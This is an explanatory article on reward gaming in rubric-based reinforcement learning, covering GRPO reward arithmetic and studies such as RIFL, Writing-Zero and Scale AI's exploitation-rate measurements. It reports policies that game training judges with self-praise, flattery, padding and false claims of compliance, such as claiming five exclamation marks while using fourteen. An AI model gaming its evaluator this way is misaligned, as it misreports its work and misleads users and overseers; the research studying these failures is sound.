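# Reward gaming and training collapse in rubric-based reinforcement learning

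## How a rubric becomes a training reward

Rubric-based reinforcement learning trains language models on tasks whose answers no program can check, such as giving medical advice or writing an essay. In reinforcement learning, the model being trained (the policy) produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the policy to make highly rewarded answers more likely. In the rubric-based version, the reward comes from a second language model, the training judge, which uses a rubric to assess each answer. The rubric is a list of weighted written criteria, usually specific to one prompt, and the judge decides which of them the answer meets.

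In mathematics and programming, developers can compare a model's final answer with a known one or run its code against tests. Training on such checks, called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, has greatly improved models' reasoning. That success created a need for rubrics to train models on questions that have no such check, such as a parent's question about a feverish baby. Two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common, and an accurate reply may still leave out the most important warning.

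Developers already had two ways to score such replies. One is a reward model, a network trained on many human choices between pairs of answers to predict which answer people would prefer. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, object that these models tend to overfit superficial features, such as length and formatting, and need large volumes of comparisons. The other is to ask a language model for a single overall grade, say from 1 to 10. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey of rubric research, argue that both approaches often reduce many-sided judgments to a coarse signal. A rubric, an idea they trace to educational measurement, breaks the judgment into separate questions that a judge can answer one at a time and a person can read and disagree with.

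### From grading to training

Researchers first used rubrics to evaluate language models. The most important example for research on reward gaming is HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 clinical conversations. According to *RubricRAG* (2026), each item pairs a user's query with a list of criteria that physicians wrote for it, and the benchmark has about 48,000 criteria in total. Some experiments use only HealthBench-Hard, a subset of its 1,000 hardest prompts.

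In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI turned rubrics into a training reward. For each of some 40,000 prompts in medicine and science, they gave a strong language model a reference answer and had it write a rubric. One prompt gives the weight and blood values of a patient with severe acidosis and asks how much sodium bicarbonate he should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric gives 5 points for the correct formula, 5 for recommending about 150 milliequivalents, and 4 for explaining why doctors correct only part of the deficit at first. Less important criteria, such as showing the calculation, are worth fewer points.

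The team then trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with OpenAI's inexpensive gpt-4o-mini as the training judge. In one variant, the judge ruled on each criterion separately and a formula combined the rulings into a weighted sum. In another, it read the rubric and gave the whole answer a single grade. Training on the single grade worked best overall, with HealthBench scores up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than those from training on grades given without a rubric. That figure may be inflated, because gpt-4o-mini also graded the test answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge could have scored well in both training and testing. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test in which a judge's preferences play almost no part, the gain was 7%. The weighted sum has since become the common form of the reward, perhaps because it is easier to inspect.

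Another paper from the same month, *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), used a different training method. Its researchers generated checklists of yes/no questions for 130,000 instructions from real chatbot conversations. A larger model scored two answers to each instruction from 0 to 100 on every checklist item, and small programs helped with items such as counting letters. The team took a weighted average of the scores and kept the 40% of answer pairs that differed most on at least one item. They then trained the model by direct preference optimization, which makes the better answer in a fixed pair more likely relative to the worse one. The model improved on all five benchmarks the team tried.

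Since the answer pairs existed before training began, the policy could not try new answers on the judge. Even so, some models in initial experiments wrote a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer itself, which the researchers took as a sign of reward gaming. In response, they added one requirement to every checklist, at the maximum weight: the response must address the request directly, without off-topic material, and suit its context.

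Rubrics written by experts are expensive, and the early collections covered few subjects. *RubricHub* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) automated the work and produced about 110,000 questions with rubrics in five domains. Medicine and science make up 27.1% each, and the rest is instruction following, writing and chat. Several frontier models first draft criteria in parallel, each with a sample answer in view, because criteria drafted from the question alone tend to be generic. Their lists are then merged to limit the effect of any one model's blind spots. Finally, a model studies two of the best answers and adds harder criteria that separate an exceptional answer from an excellent one. *RubricHub* argues that without this last step, strong models would score near the maximum and have little left to learn from. Medical and writing questions have more than 30 criteria each on average.

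Training on these rubrics raised the HealthBench score of Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, from 22.8 to 66.2. Gains this large explain the method's appeal, but HealthBench also grades answers with rubrics, so the result doesn't show whether the answers also improved in ways that no rubric lists. Two later studies of reward gaming, *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) and *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026), use the same two datasets. Both train on rubrics from RubricHub, which language models wrote, and test their medical models on HealthBench, whose criteria come from physicians.

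### One training step

A training step starts from a prompt, such as a parent writing that their baby has a fever and asking what to do. The rubric has five criteria: the answer says when to seek emergency care (weight 5), asks the baby's age (3), advises on fluids (2), advises taking the temperature (2) and has a clear layout (1). The policy writes several answers, which differ because it draws each next word at random from a set of probabilities. Gunjal and colleagues sample 16 answers per prompt, as do Yang and colleagues, while Li and colleagues sample 8. This example uses four, which is enough to show the arithmetic.

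The training judge reads each answer and returns a verdict on every criterion, 1 if the answer meets it and 0 if it does not. The reward is the share of the total weight that the answer has earned:

R = Σ wₖsₖ / Σ wₖ

Here wₖ is the weight of criterion k and sₖ is the verdict on it. Dividing by the total weight keeps the reward between 0 and 1, so rewards are comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics. Gunjal and colleagues point out that a verifiable reward is a special case of this formula, with a single criterion ("matches the known answer") of weight 1.

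| Criterion (weight) | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C | Answer D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek emergency care (5) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Asks the baby's age (3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Advises on fluids (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Advises taking the temperature (2) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Has a clear layout (1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | 8/13 | 8/13 | 3/13 | 13/13 |
| **Advantage** | 0 | 0 | −1.41 | +1.41 |

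Some rubrics also list faults that an answer should avoid. In Mahmoud and colleagues' formula, such a criterion has a negative weight, and an answer earns the absolute value of that weight when the judge finds the fault absent. The term in the numerator is then |wₖ|(1 − sₖ), and |wₖ| is added to the denominator. If the fever rubric also contained "recommends aspirin", with weight −3, an answer that did not recommend it would earn 3 of the 16 possible points, and answer A's score would rise from 8/13 to 11/16. Gunjal and colleagues get the same result by phrasing the criterion positively ("The response avoids misinformation") and scoring it like any other.

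Li and colleagues leave out penalties. Their model scored 66.2 on HealthBench when trained on positive criteria alone and 63.2 when penalties were included. They attribute the difference to the judge's low accuracy on negative criteria. Gunjal and colleagues found no difference when they removed penalties. As a result, much of the research on reward gaming concerns rubrics that award points for what an answer contains and do not separately deduct points for its faults.

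What the policy learns from an answer depends on how that answer compares with the others in its group. This is the central idea of Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), an algorithm that researchers at the company DeepSeek introduced in 2024. Its predecessor relied on a separate network to estimate how much reward to expect. GRPO dispenses with that network and uses the group's own average as the point of comparison. The result is the advantage:

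Advantage of answer i = (Rᵢ − μ) / σ

where μ is the mean reward of the group and σ is its standard deviation. In the fever example the mean is 8/13. Answers A and B lie exactly on it, C falls 5/13 below and D rises 5/13 above. The standard deviation, in the form that *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) gives for GRPO, is about 3.54/13, and 5 divided by 3.54 is 1.41.

The update then makes answer D more likely and answer C less likely, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. For each token, the algorithm divides its probability under the updated policy by its probability under the policy that wrote the answer, then multiplies this ratio by the advantage. The algorithm also limits the ratio, to between 0.8 and 1.28 in Li and colleagues' setup, which removes the incentive to move much further in one step. Standard versions of GRPO also penalize the policy for drifting from the original model,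 although Li and colleagues switched this penalty off. The policy then answers new prompts and the cycle repeats, for 600 steps in the main comparisons of Yang and colleagues.

All tokens in an answer share one advantage, so the update reinforces an empty pleasantry in answer D as strongly as the emergency advice that earned five points. A criterion that every answer in the group meets has no effect on the update. For example, all four answers ask the baby's age, which adds 3/13 to each reward and cancels when the algorithm subtracts the mean.

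Dividing by the standard deviation makes advantages larger when the rewards within a group are close together, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes. Suppose three answers earn 8/13 and a fourth, identical except for its clear layout, earns 9/13. The fourth then has an advantage of +1.73, which is more than answer D received for beating the mean by five points. Once the answers in a group do equally well on everything important, a trivial criterion can therefore affect the update as strongly as an important one would.

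Answers A and B both earn 8/13 and an advantage of zero, even though only A tells the parent when to seek emergency care. A rule that scores them the same leaves room for worse answers that satisfy the rubric.

### Proxy reward and true quality

This procedure maximizes a proxy reward, a measurable stand-in for the quality of the answer. Mahmoud and colleagues stress that the policy learns to pass the rubric as the training judge applies it, which may differ from what the rubric's writers intended. The proxy can fail because the judge credits criteria that the answer does not meet, or because the rubric omits something important.

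To find out whether the training judge has failed, researchers need a reference judge, a stronger model or panel of models that they use only for evaluation. The main reason they don't train on its verdicts directly is cost. The reference judge used by Yang and colleagues costs 20 times as much as their training judge. A reference judge estimates quality better than the training judge does, but it still makes errors. Mahmoud and colleagues report that their panel of three frontier models agrees with human graders about as well as human graders agree with one another.

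Reward gaming means raising the proxy reward without improving what the proxy was meant to measure, or while making it worse. Most papers call it reward hacking. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if some policy π′ scores higher than another policy π on the proxy but lower on the true reward. The definition does not require any intention to cheat.

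In the paper's example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic and the bedroom, the omission is harmless, because no choice of rooms can earn more proxy reward than another while being worth less to the owner. If the owner rewards only the attic, cleaning it earns more proxy reward than cleaning the other two rooms (1 against 0) but is worth less (1 against 2). The paper concludes that leaving details out is safe only if the omitted ones, taken together, do not outweigh any single detail that remains. This is a severe condition for a rubric. The fever rubric rewards clear layout, so everything it omits, including the correct dose of any medicine, would together have to matter no more than layout.

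Skalse and colleagues also prove that the problem is hard to avoid in principle. As *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) restates the theorem, on a sufficiently rich set of policies, a proxy that is safe in this sense must either rank all policies exactly as the true reward does or score them all the same. For any other proxy on such a set, the theorem shows only that some change of policy would raise the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative, since training may never reach the policies involved. On finite sets of policies, useful safe proxies do exist.

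Under a later, stricter definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024), reward hacking occurs only when optimization leaves the policy with a lower true reward than the baseline policy. A model that improved substantially and then lost half of its gain would not qualify, even though the later part of the training made it worse.

Reward overoptimization was first measured carefully in learned reward models, well before rubrics came into use. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large reward model in place of human judges because they could not afford enough human judgments. They trained smaller reward models on the large model's preferences, optimized policies against the smaller models, and tracked how the large model scored the results. The large model's "gold" score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score from the smaller models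 kept rising.

For reinforcement learning, the formula that fitted their data was

R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where R is the gain in the gold score, α and β are constants for a given reward model, and d measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). Setting the slope of this curve to zero places the peak at d = e^(α/β − 1). At about 2.7 times that distance the formula gives a gain of zero, so that a policy which travels far enough ends up no better than it began. Larger reward models gave better gold scores overall. A penalty on d, in their setup, worked much like stopping the training early: it limited the damage without raising the gold score attainable at a given distance.

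The gold standard was itself a reward model, so these results compare one learned measure with another, and people might have judged the answers differently. Still, the same curve shape has appeared under other conditions. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the same formula to methods that learn from preference pairs without a separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences to measure quality. The training in the checklist paper belongs to this family of methods. Yang and colleagues report the same rise and decline for rubric rewards.

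The term collapse-like dynamics covers three training failures. The first is a decline of this kind, in which answer quality peaks and then falls, even though the proxy reward may still be rising. In the second, answers lose their variety as policy entropy (a measure of how varied the policy's choices of next word are) drops and replies to different prompts settle into one template. In the third, rewards either stop differing between answers, which leaves GRPO with nothing to learn from, or drop suddenly in the middle of a run.

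## Self-praise, flattery and padding in reported training runs

In 2025 and 2026, several teams that trained language models on open-ended tasks reported reward gaming that was visible in the answers. The models praised their own work, explained at length how an answer met the user's request, or wrote more than the user asked for. Most of these accounts are only a few paragraphs in papers about other topics, so they offer examples and remedies but few measurements.

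### Answers that grade themselves

The clearest examples come from Meta. In *AdvancedIF*, He, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 4 Maverick, a large open model, to follow complicated instructions. In their method, called RIFL, people wrote the training prompts and a fine-tuned model wrote a rubric for each one. An answer earned a reward of 1 if the training judge found that it met every criterion, and 0 otherwise.

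Early in the experiments, the policy started adding remarks such as "all instructions are followed" and "this is a perfect response that meets all requirements!" The team concluded that these remarks misled the judge into giving undeserved rewards.

One was to train a better judge. The team had human experts grade answers criterion by criterion, trained Llama 4 Maverick to imitate their verdicts, and then used reinforcement learning to reward it for agreeing with them. Its agreement with the experts rose from 0.515 to 0.728 on F1, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.723 for OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini.

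The team also added two criteria to every rubric. The response had to be clean, "without any weird artifacts such as very verbose self-evaluation", and complete, with no final sentence cut off. Under the all-or-nothing reward, a response that failed either criterion received no reward.

He and colleagues report that the added criteria fully solved the problem in their experiments, but their evidence consists of sample answers. In one example, a teacher asks for up to five number jokes for a kindergarten class. A policy trained without the extra criteria followed each joke with a note on the requirements it met, stated that the whole set complied, revised one joke and then repeated the set. A policy trained with the criteria wrote five jokes and added nothing after them.

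In another example comparing the two judges, a user asked for a dragon-themed birthday invitation with only five exclamation marks. The policy trained with the original judge wrote an invitation containing 14, claimed a "total of 5 exclamation points" and began a series of rewrites. The policy trained with the improved judge wrote a single invitation, with no self-evaluation or other commentary, but still used ten exclamation marks.

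On the full AdvancedIF benchmark, the share of answers that met every criterion rose from 51.4% to 58.1%. Because o3-mini graded this test, the gain cannot come only from quirks of the training judge. But o3-mini used the same instructions as the training judge, so some tricks may have worked on both.

### Why self-praise can sway a judge

A training judge predicts its verdicts from the text of the user's request, the rubric and the answer, including any sentence claiming that the answer meets every requirement. A careful judge would ignore such a claim and check the answer itself, but a weaker one may become more likely to write "yes".

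In RIFL, the judge had to end its report by filling in a field named "SATISFIED_ALL_REQUIREMENTS". The policy's claim to have written a response "that meets all requirements" uses similar wording and suggests a positive entry. The resemblance may be a coincidence, but training would reinforce any wording that made the judge more likely to enter a positive result. Claims about a count, such as the number of exclamation marks, may be especially effective because the judge is a language model, and language models often count badly.

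Training can reinforce self-praise even if it rarely sways the judge. Suppose four answers to the fever question are equally good, but the judge credits one on the layout criterion only because it claims to be clearly organized. That answer receives the same advantage of +1.73 as one whose layout is actually clearer, and the update reinforces the boast along with the rest of the answer. Unlike advice about fever, which helps with few other prompts, the boast fits nearly all of them, so training can reinforce it repeatedly.

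In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that language-model judges favor long answers, flattery and self-praise. They also reproduced self-praise under controlled conditions by deliberately rewarding it.

### Explanations that crowd out the writing

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports padding in an Alibaba project on creative writing, mostly in Chinese. The padding appeared under a conventional reward model trained on about 200,000 preference pairs, so it is evidence about learned rewards in general and only indirectly about rubrics.

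The policy, Qwen3-32B-Base, learned to append explanations of how well its text suited the request. These explanations made up 22% of the average answer's length on an internal test set. Some answers also degenerated into gibberish, which the team noticed during training. The policy still scored 8.87 on WritingBench, a public benchmark, which was the highest score of any model in the comparison. The team's own evaluation model, whose scores closely matched human ratings, gave it only 2.83. An alternative policy scored 3.84 on that measure and 8.29 on WritingBench. A high score from a second automatic grader is therefore weak evidence that a policy has not gamed the first.

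The alternative policy learned from a judge that reads two answers side by side. The judge writes criteria for the prompt, critiques both answers against them, and scores each from 0 to 10. During training, it compared every answer with one picked at random from the same group. An answer earned +1 if it won and −1 otherwise.

Explanations shrank to less than 5% of the average length, compared with 10% in a model that had learned only from example answers. Yet the new judge identified the preferred text in a fixed pair less accurately than the old reward model did (57.5% against 64.7% on the team's main creative-writing test). A judge's accuracy on ready-made answers may therefore be a poor guide to how well it withstands a policy that is training against it. The team also changed the training algorithm, so the improvement may not be due to the judge alone.

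Jia and colleagues also asked people to compare two models that had started from the same fine-tuned model, one trained with the new judge and the other with the old reward model. People preferred the model trained with the new judge in 28 cases and the other in 18, and rated the two equal in the remaining 120. The improvement was small, and the model trained with the new judge still pads two of the paper's three sample answers with notes about its own work. One of these is a farewell card for a cat of 15 years, followed by a five-point explanation of the card's design.

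Answers can get shorter during training with rubric rewards. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small model, on single-turn prompts from AdvancedIF. On 81 held-out prompts, the average answer shrank from 1,097 to 733 tokens while the rubric score rose from 0.756 to 0.795. Such prompts often restrict length or format, so padding may have lowered the score. The gain in score may be slightly inflated, because the researchers used the same 81 prompts to choose which version of the model to keep.

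### Runs that slide into gaming

*Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors* (Huang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) describes how reward gaming affected whole training runs. The team, from Ant Group and Zhejiang University, built a bank of more than 10,000 rubrics and trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mid-sized open model, on instruction following, creative writing and emotionally sensitive conversation.

Gaming emerged mainly in the early stages of training, which focused on a few abilities. The policy quickly learned to exploit particular criteria, and the reward rose sharply without real improvement in the answers. Huang and colleagues call these jumps "catastrophic reward spikes" and report that training after them was ineffective. Wang and colleagues cite Huang and colleagues' paper among those that reported excess length, self-praise and a flattering tone. Like self-praise, flattery is easy for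 a policy to exploit because a compliment is short and suits almost any prompt.

Huang and colleagues identified the tricks by examining saved answers with abnormally high rewards and sorting the recurring patterns. They then wrote a defence rubric against those patterns and applied it in every later stage. In their framework, such a rubric can act as a veto, so an answer that fails it can lose the rewards it earned on all other criteria.

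A veto is stronger than an ordinary criterion, as the fever rubric shows. Suppose a developer adds "contains no self-praise" with a weight of 1, raising the total from 13 to 14. If a boast leads the judge to credit emergency advice that is missing, the answer still gains 5 points and loses only 1. Under a veto or RIFL's all-or-nothing reward, the same answer would score zero, provided the judge recognizes the boast.

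With the defence rubric in place, Huang and colleagues could train for longer and the spikes became less of a problem. The finished model gained an average of 5.2 points on seven benchmarks of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction following, but that reflects the entire training recipe, and they give no figures for the rubric's contribution. They also found that relying on a single rubric made exploitation more likely, while adding rubrics indiscriminately brought only marginal gains. They leave the precise mechanisms of gaming an open question.

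### Self-praise inside simulated output

Self-praise has also appeared in a task where the policy is not addressing a person. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a report by the Qwen Team, describes models that simulate computer environments. The policy predicts what the real system would return after an action, such as a terminal command or a tap on a phone screen. A training judge rated each prediction from 1 to 5 on format, factuality, consistency, realism and quality.

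The policy learned to insert phrases such as "operation completed successfully with all fields correctly populated" into the simulated output. It also repeated key terms from the judge's instructions that raised its scores. This self-praise is harder to rule out than a boast at the end of an essay, because real software sometimes prints such messages.

The team used three countermeasures. For some of the data, a program marked the prediction right or wrong, which praise cannot influence. Training combined the rubric reward and this check in a ratio of nine to one. The team also had the judge classify the content of each prediction and require an exact match wherever only one output could be correct, so praise added there earned no credit. Software also extracted the prediction from the rest of the policy's text, so the judge did not see any self-praise in the policy's reasoning.

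The last measure does not address praise within the prediction itself, which was the behavior the team had observed. The first two measures matter more for that, but they need a correct output to compare against, and an essay or a reply to a worried parent has none. *Qwen-AgentWorld* describes its solutions as effective and the combined reward as stable, but does not separate the effects of the three countermeasures. The project also had a training collapse with a different cause: training samples that shared long stretches of text.

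### Criteria written after the fact

Developers can easily add a hand-written criterion against a trick, but only once someone has noticed it. The checklist researchers added one in July 2025, when models began writing overviews in place of answers. *CARE* (2026) distinguishes two faults in a rubric. A criterion may contain a loophole and need rewriting, or the rubric may have no criterion for a new kind of gaming and need an addition. The defences in RIFL and *Rubric Anchors* are additions. RIFL's criterion targets "very verbose self-evaluation", and a judge might not apply it to a brief boast, a compliment to the user or a superfluous section that looks like part of the answer. *CARE* therefore proposes updating rubrics during training, as new forms of gaming emerge.

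An added criterion may also make reward gaming harder to see without stopping it. To rule this out, developers would have to measure the true quality of the answers, and few did. Jia and colleagues had human comparisons and an evaluation model that tracked human ratings. He and colleagues used benchmarks for their overall results but judged the added criteria only by reading answers. Huang and colleagues report longer and more stable training, which could also occur if a policy learned a subtler way to game the reward.

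The reports also do not establish which weakness of the judge a policy was exploiting. Wang and colleagues model a judge's score as the sum of true quality, the effects of several biases and random noise, but developers see only the total. Without RIFL's added criteria, for instance, the policy's answers were both self-congratulatory and too long, and either feature could have raised the reward. Developers also usually do not know when the gaming began, which makes it hard to connect the change in behavior to anything that happened in training. In May 2026, Mahmoud and colleagues wrote that the field still lacked a systematic characterization of reward gaming under rubrics.

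## Judges that credit criteria the answer does not meet

Mahmoud and colleagues at Scale AI studied the judge's errors separately from the rubric's omissions. To measure the errors, they followed individual criteria through training and, each time the judge newly credited one, checked that decision against stronger judges.

### A weak judge, a strong judge and a panel

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The team trained it on either 12,519 medical prompts or 19,806 science prompts, each with a rubric from RubricHub. The reference judges were a panel of three frontier models from different companies: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

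To choose training judges of clearly different quality, the team had several candidates grade the untrained policy's answers to 1,000 prompts from each field, then compared their verdicts with the panel's majority vote. They picked GPT-4o-mini as the weak judge, which agreed with the panel on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge was GPT-OSS-120B, a large open model from OpenAI, which agreed on 92% in both fields. It costs substantially more to run, which is one reason developers still use weak judges.

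The four training runs paired each of two judges with each of two fields, with otherwise identical settings. Every 25 steps, the training judge and the panel both graded the policy's answers to the same 300 test prompts.

### The exploitation rate

To separate undeserved credit from real improvement, Mahmoud and colleagues look only at newly credited criteria, meaning those that the training judge marks as met at one checkpoint but marked as unmet at the checkpoint before. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three reference judges reject:

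Exploitation rate = (weight of newly credited criteria that all three reference judges reject) / (weight of all newly credited criteria)

The fever rubric can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the training judge and the panel give these verdicts on the policy's answers at steps 100 and 125:

| Criterion (weight) | Training judge, step 100 | Training judge, step 125 | Reference judges that accept it, step 125 |
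|---|---|---|---|
| Says when to seek emergency care (5) | 0 | 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Asks the baby's age (3) | 1 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Advises on fluids (2) | 0 | 1 | 1 of 3 |
| Advises taking the temperature (2) | 0 | 1 | 3 of 3 |
| Has a clear layout (1) | 1 | 1 | 0 of 3 |

The newly credited criteria are emergency care, fluids and temperature, with a total weight of 9. Emergency care, with a weight of 5, is the only one that all three reference judges reject, so the exploitation rate is 5/9, or 56%. The credit for fluids does not count as exploitation because one reference judge accepts it. The credit for layout is also an overclaim, but it is not new, so the calculation excludes it. The study computes these sums over the criteria of all 300 prompts.

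Because the panel must be unanimous, the measure misses any overclaim that at least one reference judge also accepts. Mahmoud and colleagues therefore treat their rates as lower bounds.

| Training judge and field | Criteria wrongly credited before training | Criteria wrongly rejected before training | Exploitation rate during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, medicine | 10.3% | 6.8% | rises from 39% to 65% |
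| GPT-4o-mini, science | 19.8% | 4.4% | rises from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, medicine | 4.8% | 3.2% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B, science | 5.5% | 2.4% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run with the weak judge, almost two thirds of the credit the policy gained between checkpoints was for criteria that every reference judge considered unmet. The policy improved at first, and its reward according to the panel rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250. That reward then leveled off and ended at 0.36, while the weak judge's scores kept rising. In the run with the strong judge, the judge's scores and the panel's stayed close throughout.

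The team repeated the medical run with the weak judge on the 14-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5. The exploitation rate again began near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points. These larger policies earned more reward from the panel, as expected, but a similar proportion of their new credit was false.

HealthBench provided a check with physician-written criteria and a different grader, GPT-4.1. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Mahmoud and colleagues report that the weak-judge policy lost 25% of its earlier gain, although the scores they list imply 19%. That policy still finished well above its starting point, but the training judge's scores did not show the decline.

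### Three kinds of error

Across the four runs, the panel unanimously rejected 53,447 newly credited criteria. For each one, GPT-5.4 read the criterion and all the judges' explanations, then wrote a sentence explaining the training judge's error without mentioning the subject matter. The team grouped these sentences into three types of error.

The most common error, at 36.0%, is to pass an answer that meets only part of a compound criterion. For example, a criterion might read "recommends paracetamol and explains how to work out the dose from the baby's weight". An answer that recommends paracetamol but says nothing about the dose should fail, but the judge passes it. In nearly all errors of this type, the answer misses a second requirement, as in this example. In the rest, it gives fewer items than the criterion requires.

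In another 34.6% of cases, the judge treats implied content as if the answer had stated it. For example, a criterion might require the answer to say that antibiotics do not work against viruses, but the answer says only that the fever is probably viral and that rest and fluids are the best treatment. The judge marks the criterion as met. A doctor could infer the point about antibiotics, but a parent with leftover antibiotics might not. This type also includes answers that give the required recommendation but not the required reason for it.

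The remaining 29.4% are errors of precision, in which the judge usually credits an answer for mentioning the criterion's topic even though it doesn't make the required claim. For example, if a criterion requires the answer to say that a baby under three months with a temperature of 38°C needs to see a doctor the same day, the judge may accept "fever can be more serious in very young babies". Less often, the judge accepts a related but different concept, such as signs of infection when the criterion requires signs of dehydration.

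Similar mistakes occur in other tasks. *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?* (2026) collects errors judges made when checking research reports and code against rubrics. One judge passed a table row that included the market, the study period and the main conclusion but lacked other required fields. Another approved an answer because it was in English, the language of the user's prompt, although the rubric said otherwise. Judges can also be too strict. Claude Opus 4.7 failed an answer that described a suitable filter because the answer did not explicitly call the filter necessary.

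Clearer instructions may not help much. Mahmoud and colleagues used a grading prompt that already instructed the judge to credit a criterion with several parts only if the answer met all of them, except that one example was enough for lists introduced by "such as" or "including". Grading the whole rubric at once does not seem to cause the problem either. When the team had judges grade each medical criterion separately, agreement with human experts changed by less than 1.5 percentage points.

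These errors affect what the policy learns because they give a partial answer the same reward as a full one. If the judge credits any mention of paracetamol, an answer that also explains the dose earns no extra reward, so training does not reinforce the explanation. Training instead reinforces mentioning as many of the rubric's topics as possible.

The mix of errors barely changed during training, and it was nearly the same in both fields and for both judges, even though the weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one. The policy seems to have produced more and more of the answers that judges already misread. If it had discovered a new trick halfway through a run, one type of error would probably have grown at the expense of the others. The similarity between the judges also suggests that a better judge makes the same kinds of mistakes less often, so splitting compound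 criteria or wording them more exactly could help with any judge. The evidence for a stable mix is limited, however, because language models described and sorted the errors under instructions to ignore the content, and the three broad categories could hide changes in the specific tricks within them.

### How much a better judge helps

Replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge cut overclaims by a factor of seven and stopped the exploitation rate from rising. The improvement is surprisingly large, given that the two judges' agreement with the panel differed by only 9 percentage points in medicine. But reference judges that did not see the rubric still tended to prefer the untrained policy's answers.

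Part of the explanation is that most criteria are unmet at the start of training, so even a modest error rate makes a large share of the credits false. If the untrained policy's answers met 25 of 100 medical criteria, roughly the share of points that the panel awarded, GPT-4o-mini would wrongly credit about 10 of the other 75 and miss 7 of the 25. It would credit 28 criteria, 10 of them (36%) falsely. For GPT-OSS-120B, the same calculation gives 5 false credits out of 27, or 19%.

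These rough figures are close to the 39% measured at the start of the medical run with the weak judge and the 15–21% measured throughout the run with the strong judge. In science, the same method gives rates below the measured ones, perhaps because newly credited criteria are more doubtful than the rest. But the medical figures suggest that many of the strong judge's overclaims were ordinary mistakes rather than ones the policy learned to provoke. The weak judge's rate, however, rose far above its ordinary level.

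Whether errors are random or can be triggered by the policy matters more than the error rate, according to *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards. Random errors mostly slow learning down, because they favor no particular kind of answer. In one study, a model trained on mathematics with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions reached 72% accuracy, compared with 76% under correct rewards. Errors that a policy can trigger are far more damaging. In another study, a checker wrongly accepted any answer that contained the word "python", and the policy's accuracy on arithmetic ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

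A rising exploitation rate does not prove that the policy learned to trigger judge errors. As real improvements become harder to find, false credits make up a larger share of new credits even if their number stays the same. But Mahmoud and colleagues report that the number of overclaims also grew.

A judge's agreement with a panel also does little to predict the other habits it encourages. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues at Berkeley (2026) trained the small model Qwen3-4B-Base with five judges, which all used the same rubrics and gave each answer a single overall grade. The untrained model scored 0.257 on HealthBench, and the trained ones scored between 0.296 and 0.339 depending on the judge. The difference between the best and worst judges was therefore about as large as the gain from training with the worst one.

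GPT-OSS-120B, the strong judge in the Scale AI study, did badly in one of the Berkeley tests. On 1,000 HealthBench prompts with answers cut off at about 4,000 characters, the policy trained with it scored 0.208, below the untrained model's 0.266. The trained policy's answers had become so long that 97% reached the limit. The missing endings probably explain part of the low score, and GPT-4o-mini graded this test, so the result doesn't show that GPT-OSS-120B misapplied the rubrics. It may have applied them well and still favored answers that were far too long.

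The Berkeley team also tried training with two judges. Averaging their grades gave a HealthBench score of 0.307, between the scores from training with each judge alone (0.296 and 0.338). The score rose to 0.347 when the team excluded the roughly 5% of answers on which the judges strongly disagreed. To exclude an answer, they replaced its reward with the mean of its group, which makes its advantage zero. The best version, which also gave more weight to the more confident judge, scored 0.364. If an answer fools only one judge, the grades should differ, so this method may remove some overclaims from training. However, *Judging the Judges* does not measure overclaims, and the method cannot catch an error that both judges make.

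### Judges that reason before they score

Another way to strengthen a judge is to let it reason at length before giving a verdict. Liu, Yu and colleagues at Meta and Yale (2026) tested this approach in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. As in the reward-model experiments by Gao, Schulman and Hilton, a large model's scores stood in for true quality. The team used GPT-OSS-120B to score answers from 0 to 9, then trained smaller Qwen3 models on about 164,000 examples to give the same scores. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, while others had learned to reason first by imitating GPT-OSS-120B's reasoning. Most of the experiments used general grading instructions and no rubrics.

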